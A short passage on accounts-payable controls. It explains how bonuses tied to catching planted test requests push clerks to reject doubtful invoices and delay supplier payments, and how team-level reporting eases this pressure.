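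Planted test requests should also be used with restraint. If a clerk's bonus depends on catching them, it is safest for the clerk to reject anything doubtful, and suppliers will be paid late. Reporting results for the whole team reduces that pressure, although in a team of two each clerk can easily work out the other's score.
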